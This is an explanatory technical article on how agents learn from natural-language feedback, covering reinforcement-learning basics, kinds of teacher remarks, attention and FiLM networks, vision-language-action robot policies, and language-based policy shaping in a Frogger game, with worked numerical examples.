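# Learning from natural-language feedback in sequential decision-making

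## Feedback, states, actions and policies

Learning from natural-language feedback is a branch of machine learning in which an agent that acts step by step (such as a game character, a robot, or a program that operates other programs) improves using sentences about its behaviour. A teacher, either a person or another program, watches the agent and makes comments such as "that was wrong", "go further left" or "the cars in that lane never stop". The learning system has to use these comments to change what the agent does next.

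The idea of teaching machines through language is about as old as artificial intelligence. In *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) trace it to Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that one might teach a machine English and then bring it up like a child, and to the "Advice Taker" that John McCarthy described in 1959. For a long time the obstacle was understanding language, since an agent that doesn't know what "left" means learns nothing from hearing it. In *LLF-Bench*, a set of test tasks for agents that learn from language, Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023) attribute the field's slow start to this problem and see large language models as the solution.

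### A character crossing a road

A simple game can introduce the vocabulary. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, 2017) uses a version of the arcade game Frogger in which a character starts at the bottom of a grid and has to reach the top. Obstacles move one space each turn, left on one row and right on the next. Each turn, the character moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. Reaching the far side earns 100 points. Hitting a car, falling into the water or leaving the map loses 10 points and ends the attempt, and every other move loses 1 point.

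The state consists of the character's square, the positions of the cars and the direction each is travelling. The action is what the character does in that state, and the reward is the number that scores the result. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A character that crosses in eight moves receives seven penalties of 1 and then the reward of 100, for a total of 93. If it steps in front of a car on its third move, its total is −12.

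Researchers formalize all this as a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the harder version of the Frogger game, for example, a move had a one-in-five chance of turning into a different move. R(s, a) is the reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of future rewards. At γ = 0.9, the 100 points that arrive on the eighth move are worth about 48 at the start. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information relevant to what happens next. A snapshot that shows the cars but not their directions does not meet this condition. The simplest fix, given in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to treat the last few observations together as the state.

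Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy by trial and error. Many of its methods keep a running estimate of Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Q-learning, which Harrison and colleagues used, estimates these values for the best possible policy and adjusts them after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

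Here r is the reward for the move, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α sets how far the estimate shifts.

To act, the agent could always take the action with the highest Q-value. Early on, though, those values are guesses, and an agent that never departs from them never finds out what it is missing. The softmax rule, also known as the Boltzmann rule, turns the values into probabilities instead:

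P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the agent favours higher-valued actions. Suppose "up" has a value of 6, "stay" has a value of 4, and the other actions are ruled out. The agent goes up 88% of the time at τ = 1, 98% at τ = 0.5, and 60% at τ = 5. Murphy compares softmax with a cruder rule that takes the highest-valued action except for a random choice one time in ten. With two actions, that rule picks the better one 95% of the time, whether their values are 6 and 4 or 5.1 and 4.9. Softmax at τ = 1 picks the better action in the close pair 55% of the time. Such graded probabilities are convenient for teaching because a designer can multiply them by probabilities derived from a teacher's comments, a method known as policy shaping.

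### Why use a teacher at all

An agent can learn Frogger from the score alone, given enough attempts. But somebody has to write the scoring rule, and *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes how small mistakes in it can lead to unintended behaviour. The Frogger rule can itself encourage such behaviour. Without discounting, waiting safely at the kerb for twenty turns loses 20 points, while walking under the first car loses only 10. Until the agent has happened to reach the far side and earned 100 points, walking under the car appears better than waiting.

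A person could instead show the agent how to cross, but that takes skill the person may not have. For a robot, it can also require remote-control equipment, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Moreover, a demonstration covers only the squares the demonstrator visited. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the teacher to a sports coach, who cannot match the athlete's performance but whose comments still help. It cites agents that learned to play Atari games from human feedback and became better at them than their trainers.

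A score also contains little information. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), who train language models in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, put a pass-or-fail reward at a single bit per attempt. They describe text as richer than a score and say it takes less work to provide than a full demonstration. Much of what the score lacks is the location of the mistake. *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback* (2017) argues for feedback in sentences because a teacher can use them to point out where the error occurred and suggest a correction.

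Q-learning illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the character steps into a gap between cars from which all five actions are fatal, and all Q-values start at zero. That step is the mistake, but it incurs only the usual 1-point penalty. The update also uses the highest Q-value among the actions available in the gap, which stays at zero until the agent has tried all five. The agent therefore has to die there in five different ways before stepping into the gap starts to look worse than any other step, whereas a teacher can point out the mistake in one sentence.

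Letting trainers press a button to rate behavior as good or bad only partly solves this. Harrison and colleagues note that trainers may have to give hundreds of these ratings before the agent uses any of them, and then start over in the next environment.

### What a teacher can say about one failed crossing

In the attempt that finished on −12, the character moved up three times into the path of a car coming from the left.

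| Kind of remark | Example | What it could be evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction (before the attempt) | "Get to the far side without touching a car." | Which outcomes carry high reward |
| Critique | "That last move was terrible." | The value of an action the agent took |
| Correction | "Cross a little later." | A better trajectory near the one the agent produced |
| Action advice | "If a car is coming from the left in the next row, stay where you are." | The best action in a type of state |
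| Description of a preference | "I don't like you standing so close to traffic." | A feature the teacher cares about |
| Description of the world | "Cars in the third row move right." | The transition function T |

Feedback here means anything a teacher says about the agent's behaviour during or after it, so it includes every row except the instruction. Usage in the literature is looser. Najar and Chetouani found the word "advice" applied to rules, preferences, explanations and even demonstrations. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, sort remarks by whether the teacher means to evaluate, instruct or describe. Cheng and colleagues borrow a scheme from education research to distinguish reports on current performance, explanations of what was right or wrong in a past action, and suggestions about what to do or avoid next.

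Critique is ambiguous, even though it looks like the simplest kind of feedback. "Terrible" might mean that a move earns a low reward in itself, that it has a low Q-value because it leads to trouble later, or that it has a negative advantage, meaning it was worse than what the agent usually does in that state. Zhang and colleagues show that each interpretation has its own learning algorithms, and the choice matters because many teachers praise an improvement warmly and stop once it has become routine. An algorithm that treats praise as advantage can accommodate this, but if it treats praise as a fixed reward, the reward for good behaviour disappears.

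Silence is also ambiguous, because some trainers reward good moves and ignore bad ones, while others punish bad moves and ignore good ones. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told trainers how the agent would interpret their silence, and the agent performed well only if it interpreted silence that way.

Corrections and action advice concern things the agent did not do. "Cross a little later" does not name an action, so the system has to infer from the trajectory what crossing later would have looked like. Descriptions apply most broadly, since a remark about the third row covers every square in it, including squares the character has never visited. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) counts any declarative statement about an MDP as descriptive feedback. To use a description, however, the agent needs a way to represent the information. A plain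 Q-learner has no model of how cars move, so it cannot use a fact about their direction until that fact is converted into values or actions.

People do not use these kinds of feedback equally when free to choose. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), 104 pairs of people played a collecting game in which one player steered and the other, the teacher, sent chat messages afterwards. Automatic classification found critique in 63% of rounds, description in 34%, and statements of what the player should have done in only 6%. Such statements were rare partly because spelling out the best route was harder than naming the valuable objects. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to critique as their partners improved.

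A teacher can also compare. In a preference comparison, a person sees two trajectories and picks the better one, which people often find easier than giving an absolute score, according to *RLHF-Blender* (2023). The standard model of such choices has the same shape as softmax:

P(first preferred) = exp(β R₁) / ( exp(β R₁) + exp(β R₂) )

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two trajectories as the person values them, and β measures how reliably the choice follows that valuation. If one trajectory makes the crossing in eight moves (93 points) and the other in ten (91 points), the model predicts that the person will choose the quicker one 88% of the time at β = 1, but only 55% of the time at β = 0.1. Given many such choices, a learner searches for the reward function that best explains them. Comparisons can take little human effort. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which people judged clips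 of a second or two, and the feedback covered as little as 1% of the agent's actions. But a choice doesn't show what in the clip led the person to make it.

### Grounding the words and deciding how far to trust them

Every method must ground the feedback, which means linking its words to the particular states, actions or features they refer to. It must also determine how much weight to give the feedback.

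Metz and colleagues describe grounding as translating a raw remark into a target and a value. For "that last move was terrible", the target is the third state and the action "up", and the value is negative. A sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive, neutral or negative, can supply the value, but finding the target is harder. Sumers and colleagues choose the target based on the kind of remark. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, so learning the reward means learning the weights. "Good job" refers to the features of everything the agent just did, "top left would have been better" to the features of the actions in that corner, and "I think yellow is bad" to yellow alone. Other researchers train encoder-decoder networks, often with attention, to produce a state and an action directly from the sentence.

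Detailed feedback is no more useful than brief feedback unless the system can map it precisely enough to act on, a problem that Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call the "grounding gap" in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*. Part of the difficulty is that commands differ in scale. "Make coffee", "go to the kitchen" and "close the gripper" each require a different connection between language and control.

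The question of trust arises because teachers make mistakes and systems misread them. One approach gives the teacher a reliability C, the probability that any single verdict is right. If an action has collected Δ more approvals than disapprovals, the probability that it is a good action is

C^Δ / ( C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ )

With C = 0.8, one approval gives an estimate of 0.8 and two give 0.94. An approval and a disapproval cancel out, giving 0.5. With C = 0.5 the teacher is guessing, so feedback doesn't change the estimate. Baur and colleagues generalise the idea by treating every remark, rating or demonstration as evidence about a hidden reward function and combining the evidence with Bayes' rule. Each kind of feedback has its own formula for its probability under a given reward. In the formula for comparisons, β plays the role of C, and at β = 0 the person's choices carry no information.

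How much to trust feedback also depends on where it enters the system and how long its effect lasts. Najar and Chetouani distinguish feedback that acts on the reward, the value estimates, the policy, or a single decision. A misunderstood remark does limited harm if it biases one decision, but adding it to the reward can distort everything the agent learns from that reward. Tayal and colleagues make a related distinction between language that defines the task, language that guides one attempt without changing the model, and language that changes the model's weights and so affects every later attempt.

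### Who wrote the sentences, and what was new in the test

Researchers have studied these problems in simulations, where a grammar, a program or a model generates the language. This makes it easy to run many trials and control the errors. In experiments with human teachers, feedback can be vague or oddly phrased, and teachers sometimes say nothing. Robot trials also involve cameras and motors, and the robot must respond while a task is under way. Other researchers train language-model agents on written critiques, or work out mathematically what a learner can achieve under stated assumptions about the feedback.

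The main questions about each study are who produced the language and whether the agent was then tested in situations it had not met in training. A program that writes feedback often has access to the right answer. In one LLF-Bench environment, a simulated household, the program bases its feedback on an optimal trajectory, which few human teachers could supply. Such programs also use a limited stock of phrases, and an agent may adapt to the phrases without learning much from their content. Cheng and colleagues try to prevent this by using roughly 4 to 20 paraphrases of each message and, in several environments, by reshuffling the actions or the rooms between attempts.

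In the Frogger study, Harrison and colleagues also used generated sentences, and replaced the correct grammar rule with a random one 20% or 40% of the time to imitate careless teachers. The agents learned on three Frogger maps that had not been used to produce the sentences. Harrison and colleagues leave open whether the advice would carry over to a different game.

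## Networks that translate between language and action

Harrison and colleagues treated the grounding of remarks about Frogger as a problem of translating between English and the game's notation for states and actions. They took their network, a kind that dates from 2014 and 2015, from research on translating between human languages. Robot designers have since moved on from that kind of network but kept its most useful part, attention.

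### One vector for a whole sentence

Take the sentence "a car is coming from the left, so I move up". The network first replaces each of the eleven words with a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. An encoder then goes through these vectors in order, and at each word it combines the new vector with a summary of the words before it:

h_j = f(x_j, h_{j−1})

Here x_j is the vector for word j, and h_j, the hidden state, is the updated summary. The function f is usually a long short-term memory (LSTM) unit, which has gates that control how much of the old summary to keep. The network is called recurrent because it applies the same f at every word. In the simplest version, the last hidden state becomes the context vector c, which is the only information about the sentence that the rest of the network receives.

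The decoder is a second recurrent network. It writes the output one symbol at a time, and the probability of each symbol depends on c and on the symbols already written:

P(y | x) = Π_i P(y_i | y₁, …, y_{i−1}, c)

The Frogger network outputs a description of the 3×3 block of squares around the character, followed by the action. For the example sentence, the output should show a car on the left and end with "up". Harrison and colleagues left out the rest of the map so that the network would not learn accidental links between words and distant squares. They trained the network on pairs of sentences and correct outputs, adjusting its weights to make the correct outputs more probable. The two training sets had 1,433 and 1,497 pairs.

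The weak point is c, which has the same length whether the sentence has four words or forty, so it can lose details of long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) demonstrated this loss in English-to-French translation. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The network translated the first half correctly but ended with the French for "based on his state of health". A similar error in translating long feedback could replace the car the teacher was worried about with a different one.

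### Attention

Bahdanau and colleagues kept all the hidden states and let the decoder draw on them afresh for every symbol it writes. They also ran a second encoder from the end of the sentence to the beginning, so that each h_j reflects the words on both sides of word j. Before writing symbol i, the decoder is in hidden state s_{i−1}, and the calculation has three steps:

e_ij = score(s_{i−1}, h_j)

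α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

The score measures how relevant word j is to the next symbol. The softmax, the same formula that turned Q-values into action probabilities, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weighted sum is a context vector specific to that symbol.

Suppose only three words of the Frogger sentence matter, and their hidden states are "up" = (1, 0, 0), "car" = (0, 1, 0) and "left" = (0, 0, 1). The score is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. If the decoder's state is (2, 0, 0) just before it writes the action, the scores are 2, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, so the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the context vector consists mostly of "up". When the decoder fills in the square to the left of the character, its state might be (0, 2, 2). The weights are then 0.06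 for "up" and 0.47 each for "car" and "left". If all eleven words of the sentence are included and the other ten score zero, a score of 2 gives "up" a weight of only 0.42, so the network must learn larger gaps between scores to concentrate the weight on one word.

The scoring function can take several forms. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, compared the dot product sᵀh with sᵀWh, where W is a learned matrix, and with a small neural network that takes both vectors as input. They used the decoder's current hidden state instead of the previous one. The Frogger network follows their design.

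Attention greatly improved machine translation. Bahdanau and colleagues scored 17.82 without it and 26.75 with it on BLEU, a 100-point scale for how closely a machine's output matches human translations. Their attention network beat a plain encoder-decoder trained on sentences of up to 50 words even when it was trained only on sentences of up to 30. But all these networks were trained on hundreds of millions of words, and nobody has that much text paired with an agent's states and actions.

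### From behaviour back to language

The same kind of network can also translate actions into language. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained one to explain Frogger moves in English, given each move and the states before and after it. To get suitable sentences, they asked 12 people to think aloud while playing and then match their remarks to their moves, which produced 225 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar that could generate a sentence for every possible situation on a map.

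The network's sentence matched the correct grammar rule in 69% to 80% of the situations held back from training (a fifth of the total), depending on the map, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. The same grammar produced both the training and the test sentences, so the result shows only that the network could recover the grammar's rules.

Ehsan and colleagues also had 53 people watch three robots make identical moves. Viewers were more satisfied with the robot that explained itself than with one that only announced its moves ("I will move right") or one that displayed numbers. But the explanation was generated only from the states and the move, without the Q-values that had determined the move, so it could satisfy viewers and still be wrong about why the agent moved. The researchers acknowledge this, which is why they chose the word "rationalization".

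Both directions involve some guesswork, because many sentences can describe one move and one sentence fits many states. "A car is coming from the left" leaves most of the nine squares unspecified, so for those squares a decoder can at best give the probabilities it learned from the training pairs.

### Following a route

An agent that receives instructions has a further problem, because the right output also depends on where it is. "Turn left at the easel" does not translate into a fixed number of steps. Mei, Bansal and Walter (2015), in *Listen, Attend, and Walk*, dealt with this by giving the decoder a description of the agent's surroundings at every step:

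P(a_t | a₁, …, a_{t−1}, y_t, x) = g(s_{t−1}, z_t, y_t)

The instruction x stays the same. The world state y_t lists the floor patterns, wall paintings and objects that the agent can see ahead, to the left and to the right. The context vector z_t comes from attention over the instruction. The network outputs one action at a time until it outputs "stop". Mei and colleagues also let the attention mechanism use the original word vectors along with the hidden states, expecting this to make it easier to match a word like "easel" directly to an easel in view.

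The training data were about 2,000 single sentences paired with action sequences, taken from route directions that six people had written for three virtual buildings. Mei and colleagues did not correct spelling mistakes or places where a writer had confused left and right. In a building it had not trained on, the network reached exactly the right spot, facing the right way, for 70% of single sentences. The best earlier system, which relied on specialised language-parsing tools, reached 65%. On whole paragraphs, where one wrong turn throws off every later step, the network succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 35% for the best earlier system.

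Mei and colleagues then removed parts of the network to see what each contributed. Replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones lowered single-sentence accuracy by only 2 points, to 68%. Removing the encoder, so that the decoder worked from isolated word vectors, lowered it to 62%. They suggest that the encoder helps by putting each word in context, which lets the network distinguish "turn right before" from "turn right after". Attention mattered less here than in the translation results, probably because single route sentences are short and the version with equal weights still used an average of every word's hidden state, so there was less detail to lose.

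This network followed instructions given in advance. It had no means of using a comment on a route it had already walked.

### Concatenation and feature-wise modulation

Often a policy network already exists, with a state vector as its input, and the designer only wants to add a sentence. The simplest way is to encode the sentence as a vector l and attach it to the end of the state vector s. The next layer multiplies the combined vector by a matrix of weights, and the product splits into two parts:

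W [s ; l] = W_s s + W_l l

The second part depends only on the sentence. Within that layer, then, the sentence adds the same amount whatever state the agent is in. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, point this out and propose letting the sentence multiply the features as well. In their method, feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), a small network computes two numbers for each feature F of the state, a scale γ and a shift β:

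FiLM(F) = γF + β

Suppose a Frogger state has two features, the closeness of the nearest car (0.8) and the closeness of the far side (0.5). "Stay well clear of the traffic" could produce a scale of 3 for the first feature, raising it to 2.4, and leave the second unchanged. "The cars have all stopped, ignore them" could produce a scale of 0, which removes the first feature however close the cars are. A shift of −0.8 would cancel it only when the closeness was exactly 0.8. Later layers can make up for some of this limitation. For example, if the next step turns negative numbers into zero, a large negative shift will also remove a feature. FiLM can produce these effects directly, using two numbers per feature.

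Perez and colleagues tested FiLM on generated questions about pictures of coloured blocks, such as how many objects share a certain size. It answered 97.7% correctly, compared with 92.6% for people and 76.6% for a network that used attention over regions of the picture. The result supports FiLM as a way of combining words with images, but the task involved no actions, so it doesn't show how well FiLM would work in a policy.

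The networks that compute γ and β train together with the rest of the policy, so FiLM does not require a particular kind of paired data. Each training example typically contains a state, a sentence and the correct action. FiLM outputs an adjusted state vector, from which the policy computes its action as before. FiLM compresses the whole sentence into one vector before computing the scales and shifts, which is a problem attention was meant to avoid. This may not matter for "put the corn in the pot", but it could for a long critique.

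### Matching descriptions with behaviour

Another approach is to learn which sentences and behaviours belong together, without producing one from the other. Rana, Melnik and Sünderhauf (2023), in *Contrastive Language, Action, and State Pre-training for Robot Learning*, built a system called CLASP for this purpose. One encoder turns a sentence into a vector z_l, and another turns a whole trajectory into a vector z_b of the same length. Training uses batches of N matching pairs. For trajectory i, the loss is

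L_i = −log [ exp(z_bi · z_li / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_bi · z_lj / τ) ]

The fraction is a softmax over all the sentences in the batch, and the loss is small when the correct sentence gets most of the probability. For example, with τ = 1, if the dot product is 2 for the correct sentence and 0 for each of two others, the correct sentence gets a probability of 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. Training moves matching vectors closer together and the others further apart. A second term applies the same loss in the other direction, comparing each sentence with all the trajectories in the batch.

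This kind of loss comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Behaviour complicates the matching because a robot can "push the blue cube to the left" along many paths, and people can describe each path in many ways. Rana and colleagues therefore had each encoder output a mean and a variance, then sampled the vector from that distribution, so that a sentence covers a region of the space rather than a single point.

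CLASP was trained on recordings of a robot arm pushing eight plastic blocks around a board, each with a written description. Given an unseen trajectory, it ranked the correct description first 73% of the time, compared with 40% for a version that used single points. Given a description, it ranked the correct trajectory first 67% of the time, compared with 87% for the single-point version. These percentages are all rounded multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests a very small test set, so the differences could be partly luck.

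An alignment of this kind only scores how well a sentence fits a behaviour, so Rana and colleagues attached further networks to it to produce captions and movements. The captioning network described 47% of unseen trajectories correctly, and many of its errors came from confusing similar blocks, such as a yellow pentagon and a yellow star. Of the movements generated from text, 60% were "useful", compared with 28% of random movements. "Useful" meant that the arm rearranged blocks without pushing them off the board, which is a much lower standard than doing what the text described.

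### Rewriting a trajectory

A correction such as "go slower when next to the fragile glasses" applies to a movement the robot has already planned. *LATTE* (Bucker, Figueredo and colleagues, 2022) trained a network to take both the planned movement and the person's comment on it as inputs, and to output a modified movement. Because it combines the two, this design is the closest of these to feedback as a teacher would give it.

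LATTE uses a transformer, a network that replaces recurrence with attention. Each position in a sequence produces a query, a key and a value. The network scores the query of one position against the keys of others, applies a softmax to the scores, and uses the results to compute a weighted sum of the values. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, while in cross-attention the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another, as when a decoder attends to the words of a sentence.

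The original trajectory consists of 40 waypoints, each with three coordinates and a speed. LATTE processes it as follows:

1. A pretrained language model, BERT, turns the sentence into a vector. CLIP compares the sentence with a picture of each nearby object, to identify which one the person means.
2. A transformer encoder takes the waypoints together with the positions of the objects and works out how they relate in space.
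3. A transformer decoder combines the results and writes new waypoints one at a time, using those it has already written.
4. A final check moves each waypoint from its old position towards the new one and stops it if it would enter a forbidden region.

Bucker and colleagues kept the weights of BERT and CLIP fixed, hoping the models' knowledge of synonyms would make up for a small vocabulary in the training data. They used a program to generate all 100,000 training and test examples. Each one combined a random path, some objects, a stock sentence about position, speed or distance from an object, and a modified path computed by a handwritten rule. Most of the benefit came from the first 10,000 examples.

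LATTE's mean squared error was about half that of leaving the path unchanged, but its mean absolute error was only 16% lower. Most corrections alter only part of a path, so the unchanged path is already close to the target. In a more informative user study, ten people typed whatever corrections they liked, and nearly half of their messages contained words that were absent from the training data. They judged the new path better in 46% of cases, the same in 30% and worse in 24%. With sentences in the training vocabulary, the figures were 66%, 26% and 8%. The pretrained language models thus helped with unfamiliar wording but did not remove the problem. In *Reshaping Robot Trajectories Using Natural Language Commands* (2022), which describes an earlier version limited to flat paths, users still preferred typing a correction to guiding the arm by hand or programming a cost function.

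### Vision-language-action models

Current robot policies no longer rely on a separate translator for each task. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, survey the designs that have taken over. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts as a model trained on images and text from the web, and its designers then train it further on recordings of robots at work. It computes

π(A_t | I_t, ℓ_t, q_t)

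where I_t stands for the camera images, ℓ_t for the instruction and q_t for the positions of the robot's joints. The output A_t is usually a chunk, meaning a short series of future actions. The paired data are demonstrations that include all of these, and the amounts are far larger than in the older studies. The model π0 (2024) used about 10,000 hours of robot data, and LingBot-VLA (2026) about 20,000. GR00T N1.7, from the chipmaker Nvidia, added 20,000 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view.

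OpenVLA, an open model released in 2024, cuts each camera image into 256 patches and converts each patch into the same kind of vector that it uses for words. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) describes placing the patches, the robot's joint positions and the words in a single sequence. This is also concatenation, but the pieces stay separate, so attention can connect any word with any patch. The original OpenVLA then outputs seven symbols per step: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Each symbol represents one of 256 intervals between −1 and 1. The decoder writes the symbols one by one, as a recurrent decoder writes words, and this makes it slow, at about four actions per second in Kim and colleagues' tests.

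Changing the model to output eight steps of action at once, as ordinary numbers, raised its success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, from 76.5% to 95.3% with the same inputs. The changed model also produced actions 26 times as fast.

Most leading systems now use flow matching, which Kadam and Parsa call the current default. Suppose the correct value for one part of an action is 0.6. During training, the program draws a random number, say −0.4, picks a point between the two, and trains the network to output the direction from the random number to the correct value, here +1.0. To act, the robot starts from a fresh random number and follows the predicted directions in small steps. This lets the model represent several good ways of doing a task, whereas a network that predicts a single number might output a poor compromise between them. But Kim and colleagues found almost no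 difference on LIBERO between direct prediction and diffusion, a closely related method that also starts from random numbers.

A separate part of the network, the action expert, usually generates the actions. According to *ROCKET* (2026), π0 combines a language model of about 2 billion parameters with an action expert of 300 million. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes SmolVLA, a small model whose expert generates 50 actions in ten steps. The expert's layers alternate between self-attention over the actions and cross-attention to the vision-language model. The cross-attention connects the words to the movements, using the idea from the 2014 translation network. Newer models from 2026, such as Qwen-VLA and π0.7, also generate their actions by flow matching.

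A standard VLA still handles feedback poorly. Its language input is an instruction, and most models receive only current observations, so "That last move was terrible" refers to something no longer in the input. Some designs add a second model that can handle such remarks. In Hi Robot (2025), a high-level model accepts corrections while the robot is working and turns them into short instructions, which a π0 policy carries out.

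### How much the words influence the movement

A policy can learn to ignore the words in its input. With three cameras, a model like OpenVLA receives 768 image patches alongside a command as short as "scoop raisins into bowl". During training it can often predict the right movement from the images alone.

Kim and colleagues ran into this problem with a two-armed robot that had to scoop one of three ingredients or put one of three vegetables into a pot. They added FiLM, which used the average of the word vectors to scale and shift the image features throughout the vision network. Without FiLM, the robot went for the item named in the command only 33% of the time, the rate expected from random choice. The policy could still attend to the words in its input sequence, but it had not learned to depend on them. The test was small, with 12 trials for scooping and 24 for the pot.

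Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, tested the same weakness more directly. They trained a VLA on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target", then kept the instruction fixed while changing the image. With the matching image, the arm moved in the instructed direction in 98 of 100 cases. With no image, it did so in 63, not far above the 50 expected by chance. With an image from a movement in the opposite direction, it did so in only 35, so it followed the image more often than the instruction. They tested a single small model that had never trained without images, which may explain some of the drop. But Kadam and Parsa report that many models also largely ignored the instructions on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes and instructions.

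This is a serious weakness for corrections, because a correction often asks for something other than what the scene suggests. To address it, Lin and colleagues cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short segments, described each one in words such as "lower the object downward", and trained the model on the words and movements without the images. Combining this with ordinary training raised success on real-robot tasks to 83%, 45 percentage points higher than a model with no robot pretraining. The segment descriptions also resemble the way people phrase corrections more closely than typical task instructions do.

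## Simulated teachers whose descriptions become action advice

Harrison and colleagues' translation network turns a sentence about Frogger into a 3×3 block of squares and a move. A Q-learning agent plays the game, on maps the network was not trained on, and combines its own action probabilities with the network's. Harrison and colleagues took the rule for combining them from policy shaping, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* (2013) for teachers who only label moves "right" or "wrong".

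### Multiplying two policies

The usual practice at the time was to turn each label into extra reward. Somebody then had to decide how many points "right" was worth, and the best number depended on the game and on how reliable the teacher was. Griffith and colleagues treated a label as evidence about which action is best in that state. If each state has exactly one best action, their formula for the teacher's policy simplifies to the following, where C is again the teacher's reliability and Δ_a is the net number of approvals for action a:

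P_c(a) ∝ ( C / (1 − C) )^Δ_a

At C = 0.8, each net approval multiplies an action's weight by 4. If "up" has two approvals, "left" has no labels and "stay" has one disapproval, the weights are 16, 1 and ¼, which gives probabilities of 93%, 6% and 1%.

The agent then multiplies this policy by its own, P_q, which comes from the softmax over Q-values:

P(a) = P_q(a) P_c(a) / Σ_b P_q(b) P_c(b)

Suppose the agent's probabilities for "up", "stay" and "left" are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher's are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.10, 0.21 and 0.02, which add up to 0.33. Dividing by that total gives about 0.30, 0.64 and 0.06, so the agent will usually stay, although its own first choice was to go up.

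Multiplication is the correct way to combine two sources that err independently. If both repeat the same mistake, the product counts it twice. A source that gives every action the same probability cancels out of the formula, so a teacher who has said nothing about a state has no effect there. If the two policies were averaged instead, a silent teacher would push the agent towards random moves.

Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping with a simulated teacher that looked up the best move in a table. In a 4×4 Frogger game with a correct label after every move, policy shaping scored 0.45 for its improvement over an agent without feedback, and the best of three rival methods scored 0.16. When only 55% of the labels were correct, the scores were 0.16 and 0.04. But in a small Pac-Man game where the teacher labelled half the moves and got 80% of those labels right, policy shaping scored 0.13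 and a rival method scored 0.25.

A label applies only to the state in which the teacher gave it. Even a 6×6 Frogger game with four cars had 33,360 states, and teachers have commented on almost none of the states in a new map. Harrison and colleagues wanted to use language to apply the advice to those states.

### Finding a sentence for a new state

They kept the product formula and replaced P_c with what they call a language-based critique policy. Despite the name, its sentences contain no verdicts. They describe what a player did and why, and the system treats each described move as a recommendation. It works as follows:

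1. Players make moves and describe them. The system stores each sentence with the 3×3 block the player was in and the move.
2. The translation network trains on these examples.
3. When the agent enters a state s, the system goes through every stored sentence i and every action a, and computes log P(s, a | i), the log probability that the network would produce this block and this action from that sentence. It keeps the sentence with the highest value.
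4. That sentence's scores for the five actions become the advice.

The search in step 3 is necessary because the network takes sentences as input and cannot take a state. With 1,433 stored sentences and five actions, the search requires 7,165 scores for each new block.

Since the decoder writes the block before the action, each score has two parts:

log P(s, a | i) = log P(s | i) + log P(a | s, i)

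Suppose one stored sentence assigns a probability of 0.02 to the current block and, for that block, 0.9 to "up". Another assigns 0.03 to the block but only 0.5 to its best action, "stay". The joint probabilities are 0.018 and 0.015, so the system picks the first sentence, even though the second fits the surroundings better. The search favours sentences that assign a high probability to one action. Once the system has picked a sentence, the block's probability, P(s | i), is the same for all five actions and cancels when the scores are turned into probabilities.

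### Fading the advice out

In the original method, the teacher keeps adding labels while the agent learns, so later labels can outvote a bad one. The language network finishes its training before the agent starts, and nothing afterwards corrects its mistakes. Harrison and colleagues therefore added a temperature:

P_lc(a) = exp( log p_a / τ ) / Σ_b exp( log p_b / τ )

Here p_a is the probability that the network gives to action a. Because exp(log p / τ) equals p^(1/τ), the formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. As τ grows, the powers all approach 1 and the advice becomes uniform, at which point it cancels out of the product. For the probabilities in the earlier example:

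| τ | Advice (up, stay, left) | Agent's final policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07, 0.91, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.87, 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.64, 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.32, 0.41, 0.28 | 0.47, 0.36, 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.31, 0.20 |

Starting with a small τ and increasing it during learning worked well. The agent follows the advice at first and relies more on its own experience later.

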